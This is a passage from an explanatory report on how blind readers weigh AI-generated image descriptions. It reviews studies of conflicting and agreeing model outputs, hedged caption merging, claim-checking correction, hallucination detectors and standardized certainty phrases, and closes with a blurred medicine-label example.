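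Lower trust was reasonable here because Chen and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult images. The study included no easy images, so it cannot show whether trust would stay high when the descriptions were accurate.

### Conflicting answers to a factual question

Chen and colleagues drew on a 2024 text-only experiment that helps distinguish judgment from skepticism. In it, 252 online participants in the US and UK tried to name the European country with the most Nobel laureates in science. They then read one, two or three passages from a fictional AI assistant. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

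People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable. The table shows how many participants who first gave a different answer switched to the AI's. It leaves out people who saw only one passage for each country, because they had no majority to follow.

| Passages | AI's main answer was right | AI's main answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All the same, or only one | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
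| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Conflict made people less willing to follow the majority, but the drop was about the same whether the majority was right or wrong, so on this measure they didn't get better at judging when to trust it. The groups were small, and the smallest had 16 people.

Comprehension scores are more encouraging, as people who saw a conflict answered more questions about the text correctly, after adjustment for how many passages were correct. Some said the differences made them stop and think. The benefit was clear with two passages but not with three, where some participants went with the majority.

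A simulation using the same data covered AI systems that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. At every accuracy level, showing two or three passages lowered people's opinion of the AI compared with showing one. With two passages, the drop shrank as accuracy increased, but three passages still lowered the ratings of even very accurate systems.

Participants who noticed a conflict could use what they already knew about Nobel Prizes. A blind reader has no such knowledge about a stranger's photo, so the benefit may be smaller for image descriptions.

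### Exploring an image by touch

ImageExplorer, a University of Michigan app described in a 2022 paper, writes a caption for an image and detects the objects in it, so users can compare the two. Users move a finger across the screen to hear what is where, and can open a second layer to explore the parts of an object. If the caption mentions a man with a tennis racquet but the user finds only a man, the user has reason to doubt the racquet.

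*Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of exploration made blind participants more skeptical of AI errors than reading AI captions did. As with conflicting descriptions, greater skepticism does not necessarily mean that people got better at telling which details were false.

The labels under the user's finger are also AI output, so a University of Michigan page about the app goes too far in stating that it allows "independent verification of captions". In University of Michigan's *New apps for visually impaired users provide virtual labels for controls*, Anhong Guo, who worked on the app, explains that it combines several AI tools. A missing racquet label might mean that the caption is wrong or that the object detector missed the racquet, and both tools might mistake the same object for a racquet.

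### When the descriptions agree

Readers tend to trust agreement. One of Chen and colleagues' participants felt "pretty secure" about the points the summary listed as agreed. In the Nobel experiment, 16 people started with the right country and then read two or three passages that all gave the wrong one. Fifteen of them gave up their correct answer.

Agreement is strong evidence only if the descriptions tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each wrong about a certain kind of detail 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, and wrong models always give the same wrong answer, a detail on which all three agree is false only about 0.1% of the time:

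0.1³ ÷ (0.1³ + 0.9³) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of images mislead all three models in the same way, and the models' other errors are independent. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but a detail they all agree on is now false about 6% of the time, so agreement removes less than half of the risk.

Different models make some of the same errors. In Garg and colleagues' study, three of the four models mistook the same pack of Sprite Zero for Pepsi, so a reader who trusted the majority would have been wrong. Agreement among one model's repeated answers is even weaker evidence, since many invented objects recur when the prompt is reworded.

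Chen and colleagues' prototype could show agreement between descriptions either as percentages or by listing the models behind each version of a detail. Glass was the coffee table's material in 33% of the descriptions, but all of those came from Claude. The percentage would have been the same if each of the three models had mentioned glass once. Five participants preferred to see the models, four preferred percentages, and four wanted neither. Two preferred phrases such as "well-supported".

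Lack of agreement can mislead readers too. One participant flagged Romania on the ancestry map because only some models mentioned it, but the detail was correct. The other models had described different parts of a crowded map. If two other descriptions each mention half of an image's relevant facts, and their omissions are independent, about a quarter of the true details in the first description will appear in neither of the others. A detail that appears only once therefore deserves less suspicion than one that another description contradicts.

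## How can a description be made to show which details are reliable?

A developer can ask a model for tentative wording, check the claims it writes, have a detector mark the suspect parts, or give its hedges fixed meanings. Checking and rewriting claims improves accuracy scores. Asking for tentative wording reliably produces hedges, but not necessarily on the right details. The main studies of these methods used benchmarks, sighted raters or doctors, so they don't show how well the methods work for blind readers.

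### Asking for tentative wording

*IC3* (Chan, Myers and colleagues, 2023) merges several captions of an image into one sentence. A captioning model first writes ten captions, with some randomness in word choice so that they differ. GPT-3 then summarizes them without seeing the image. The prompt describes the captions as coming from "different (possibly incorrect) people", instructs GPT-3 to identify anything it is unsure of, and supplies the summary's opening words, "I'm not sure, but the image is likely of". The idea is that disagreement between the captions reveals what the captioning model is unsure about.

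Chan and colleagues tested the effect of the request for doubt by comparing the prompt with and without it on 200 MSCOCO photos. They ran the comparison on captions from BLIP, a small captioning model, and again on captions written by people.

| Captions merged | Prompt asks for doubt | Results with a hedging word | Judged more helpful | Judged more correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP's | yes | 62.5% | 52% | 72% |
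| BLIP's | no | 4.0% | 44% | 18% |
| People's | yes | 52.0% | 35% | 53% |
| People's | no | 0% | 29% | 26% |

The last two columns don't add up to 100% for each pair because some comparisons had no winner.

With BLIP's captions, the hedged versions won four times as often on correctness but only slightly more often on helpfulness. The correctness result doesn't show that the hedged versions contained fewer invented details, because a hedge makes a claim harder to call wrong. A rater who sees a man in an orange shirt may accept "possibly wearing an orange outfit or raincoat" but reject "wearing an orange raincoat".

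The results for human captions also suggest that the prompt causes some of the hedging. People who could see the photos wrote those captions, yet half of the merged versions contained a hedge. Some of those hedges may reflect real disagreements between people, but a summary that must begin with "I'm not sure" is likely to hedge anyway.

Hedges can also make a caption tedious to hear. One *IC3* caption describes a cake and then lists four other desserts it might be, most of them kinds of pancake. A person described the same photo as "A plate that has a dessert on it." Another caption's hedge wrongly counts mashed potatoes as meat: "possibly a meat dish, such as chicken or mashed potatoes".

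Merging captions can introduce errors too. If half the captions mention a dog and the other half a cat, GPT-3 may write that the photo shows both. The merged descriptions that Chen, Iyer and Pavel tested with blind readers avoid this by keeping conflicting versions side by side.

Merging improved coverage. The merged captions included 35% of the nouns in people's captions of the same photos, compared with 27% for BLIP's ordinary captions. Merging cost about one cent per image with GPT-3 and a tenth of a cent with GPT-3.5. Ten drafts of a 200-word description would take much longer to write and merge than ten one-sentence captions. Asking for hedges in a single draft would be cheaper, but Chan and colleagues did not test that.

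The raters were paid online workers who could see the photos. They judged whether a caption would help someone who couldn't, but did not have to rely on it themselves.

### Checking the description after writing it

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, present a method called CapMAS that corrects a finished description in three steps:

1. A language model splits the description into claims.
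2. A multimodal model looks at the image and answers "True or False?" for each claim separately.
3. The language model rewrites the description, using lists of the claims that passed and failed.

The second step uses the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. In simplified form, the score for each claim is:

hallucination score = −log(probability of "True" − probability of "False")

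A claim fails if its score is above a cutoff or if "False" is at least as likely as "True". When the two probabilities add up to 100%, a claim needs a probability of about 68% for "True" to pass at a cutoff of 1.0, and about 87% at a stricter cutoff of 0.3.

Lee and colleagues check claims separately because other signals worked poorly in long descriptions. They tested ways to detect invented objects in descriptions by LLaVA-NeXT, a small open model. Using the probability of the object's own tokens gave an AUROC of 0.58, and counting how often the object recurred in 40 descriptions gave 0.74. Asking a separate question about each object, such as "Is there a kettle in the photo?", gave 0.81. The first two signals could not identify hallucinations after the 192nd token, which is a problem for any method that relies on agreement between long drafts.

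The table shows the results with a cutoff tuned on five examples. Factuality is the share of claims that GPT-4o judged true, using the image and a human-written description. Coverage is based on about 50 multiple-choice questions per image, which a language model answers from the description alone.

| Description written by | Claims checked by | Factuality before | Factuality after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
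|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 59.9 | 72.2 | 47.9 | 46.9 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 65.5 | 75.9 | 48.2 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4V | InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 77.1 | 82.1 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4V | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 77.1 | 85.3 | 53.5 | 48.4 |

InternVL made GPT-4V's descriptions more factual without lowering coverage, even though its own descriptions were less accurate than GPT-4V's. LLaVA-NeXT-13B raised factuality further but lowered coverage by five points, because it also rejected details that GPT-4V had described correctly.

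The factuality scores are better for comparing versions than for estimating error rates. Careful human descriptions of another set of images scored only 62.8, which Lee and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's limited understanding of images.

A stricter cutoff doesn't always improve factuality. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, lowering the cutoff from 1.0 to 0.5 raised factuality from 72.2 to 76.9 and reduced coverage from 46.9 to 43.7. Lowering it again to 0.3 left factuality unchanged and reduced coverage to 40.0.

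Asking GPT-4V to compare its descriptions with the images and revise them made the descriptions worse. Factuality fell from 77.1 to 72.3 after one round and to 69.8 after three, and coverage fell from 53.5 to 49.7. The prompt asked for completeness as well as corrections, so the model may have added new mistakes while fixing old ones.

*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained separate models to mark the wrong words in an answer, name the type of error and explain it. With this more specific feedback, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 69% to 81%. The training data covers tasks such as math and reading text as well as image description, and includes errors that Gemini-3-Pro inserted into correct answers. Since inserted errors are easier to find than real ones, the gain may be smaller for long descriptions.

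Developers can also try to prevent errors. Peng and colleagues' early intervention filters sentences as the model writes them. *ReflectCAP* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the model notes on what it tends to invent or overlook.

Correcting a description makes the user wait longer for it. An app can start reading an ordinary description aloud while the model is still writing, but CapMAS has to finish the whole text, then check and rewrite it. The checks can run in parallel and each needs only a one-word answer, so most of the extra processing time comes from the rewrite.

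The corrected description adds no hedges or warnings to listen to, but it also doesn't show which details were doubtful. The reader can't tell a deleted detail from one the model never mentioned, and a wrong claim that passes the check is still stated as fact. The scores from the second step could be used to hedge doubtful claims instead of deleting them, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. Their human annotators helped build and validate the benchmarks, but the study did not test the corrected descriptions on readers.

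### Marking doubtful passages

A detector flags the parts of a description most likely to be wrong without changing the text. For *HalDec-Bench*, annotators labeled about 93,000 sentences from captions by ten models. Each detector received an image and one sentence at a time, and scored the sentence's correctness from 0 to 100.

The table gives AUROC for five detectors on captions by four of the models. The last column averages the results for eight captioning models. ShareGPT's captioner is a small open model from 2023.

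| Detector | ShareGPT's captions | GPT-4o's captions | GPT-5's captions | Gemini-3-Pro's captions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Llama-4 400B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Gemini-3-Pro was the best model on average at detecting errors in captions, but it did barely better than chance on its own captions. Bias toward its own text explains only part of this, because every model had trouble finding the errors in Gemini-3-Pro's captions. The best score on them was 0.62, by a Qwen3 model.

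GPT-4o is a clearer case of self-preference. It scored 0.58 on its own captions, while GPT-5 and Llama-4 both scored 0.72 on those same captions, and it rated its own false sentences as more correct than Llama-4's. But GPT-5 was the second-best detector of errors in its own captions. A developer therefore needs to test a detector on the model it will check, and a detector from another company is often the safer choice.

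Detectors gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were true. They scored each sentence separately, so its position could not have directly affected the score. Opening sentences may have scored higher because they tend to be generic. Detectors were also weak at finding wrong counts and errors about which way something faces.

Even a fairly good detector would flag many correct sentences. About 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences contained an error, and the best detector had an AUROC of 0.76 on those sentences. If the scores of true and false sentences follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches half the errors would flag about 18 of every 100 sentences, and only three of them would be wrong.

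Averaging two detectors, GPT-5-mini and a smaller Llama-4 model, raised AUROC on GPT-5's captions slightly, by 0.03 over the better of the two. Another option is to mark the sentences that seem most reliable. The 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama-4 rated highest had an error rate of 5%, compared with 8% overall.

Marking the exact words that are wrong is harder than marking the sentence that contains them. Four models were given sentences known to contain an error and had to find the wrong part. The best, Llama-4 400B, averaged 24% on the main measure of agreement with the annotators' marks. The strongest detectors were not part of this test, but newer models also did poorly in *DetailVerifyBench*, where they searched whole captions for errors.

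Marking preserves coverage but requires an extra model call for each sentence. Screen-reader users also have to hear each warning, as a few words or a sound before the marked sentence. At the rate estimated above, a ten-sentence description would have about two warnings, usually on true sentences. *HalDec-Bench* does not test how readers respond. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment with shaded words, marking doubt did not make people more accurate.

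### Agreeing on what the hedges mean

Hedges are more useful if everyone reads them the same way. Radiologists have worked on this for years because other doctors act on their reports. In *How sure are you, doctor?*, Panicek and Hricak describe a standard list of certainty phrases they developed in 2009. Each radiology report includes the list, so readers don't have to remember the definitions.

Assigning numbers to hedging phrases takes considerable work. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* collected 42 common ones from chest X-ray reports and had four language models compare sentences containing different phrases. The models chose the sentence that expressed more certainty that a finding was present. Each model judged every pair of phrases ten times, for a total of 34,440 comparisons. A rating system designed for competitive games turned the results into a ranking.

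Six doctors compared 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with the ranking 78% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Individual doctors' agreement ranged from 66% to 86%.

Two radiologists then estimated probabilities for the top and bottom phrases, averaging 84% for "most likely" and 17% for "less likely". The researchers fitted a curve through these two points to get the other probabilities, so those probabilities are less certain than the order of the phrases.

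A phrase's meaning depends on its sentence, so the researchers compared each uncertain finding with the ranked phrases in context. This cost about 4.5 cents per finding. An app that writes its own descriptions could avoid this step by choosing from a short list of phrases and always using each one the same way.

Such a list should define ranges, not single percentages. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) points out that "maybe" and "exactly equal probability" may both center on 50%, but "maybe" covers a much wider range. A few levels may be enough, and *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* recommends three. When reviewers checked the wording of reports against set thresholds, without looking at the scans again, the share classed as indeterminate fell from 15.5% to 12.0%.

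Readers may welcome standard wording more than writers do. In *Communication in radiology*, a study at a cancer center, 86% of referring physicians supported a standard list of phrases, compared with just under 70% of radiologists. The two groups gave many phrases similar average ratings, but individual ratings varied widely.

Fixed hedges add only a word or two to each doubtful claim and do not reduce coverage. But blind users would have to learn the definitions, and hearing the full list with every description would be tiresome. An app could explain the definitions once and repeat them on request. These studies tested doctors, who share training and read such reports regularly, so members of the public may find the scale harder to use.

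The model's hedges also have to be calibrated to the definitions. Confidence training can help with this, but existing tests mostly cover short answers.

### A blurred medicine label

Suppose a blind person photographs a bottle of cough syrup. The label reads "Take 5 ml twice a day", but the 5 is blurred and looks more like an 8. The model gives 8 ml a 70% chance of being right. The table shows how each method might word the instruction.

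| Method | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| None | The label says to take 8 ml twice a day. |
| Merged captions with hedges | The label possibly says to take 8 ml, or 5 ml, twice a day. |
| Correction with a cutoff of 1.0 | The label says to take 8 ml twice a day. |
| Correction with a cutoff of 0.5 | The label says to take it twice a day. |
| Detector | Possibly wrong: the label says to take 8 ml twice a day. |
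| Fixed hedges | The label says to take it twice a day. The dose is likely 8 ml. |

Only the merged version includes the correct dose, but it doesn't show which dose to take. It could also have the same error as the dog and cat example, with instructions to take 8 ml and then 5 ml.

Correction depends on the cutoff. If the checking model also gives the claim a 70% chance of being true, the claim's score is 0.92. With a cutoff of 1.0, the claim passes and the reader hears the wrong dose stated as fact. With a cutoff of 0.5, the claim is removed, which is safer, but the reader doesn't learn that the label gives a dose or that a better photo might show it.

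The detector's warning covers the whole sentence, so the reader can't tell whether the dose or the frequency is in doubt. If the detector misses the error, the reader gets no warning. The fixed hedge shows which detail is doubtful and roughly how likely it is to be wrong, but a dose with a 30% chance of being wrong is far too risky to act on.

The app therefore needs a rule not to state a dose unless the reading is nearly certain. It could say, "The label says to take this twice a day, but the dose is too blurred to read. Try a closer photo, or ask a pharmacist." This is 25 words instead of the original 10, but the extra length is probably acceptable here because the remark about blur explains why the app can't give the dose.
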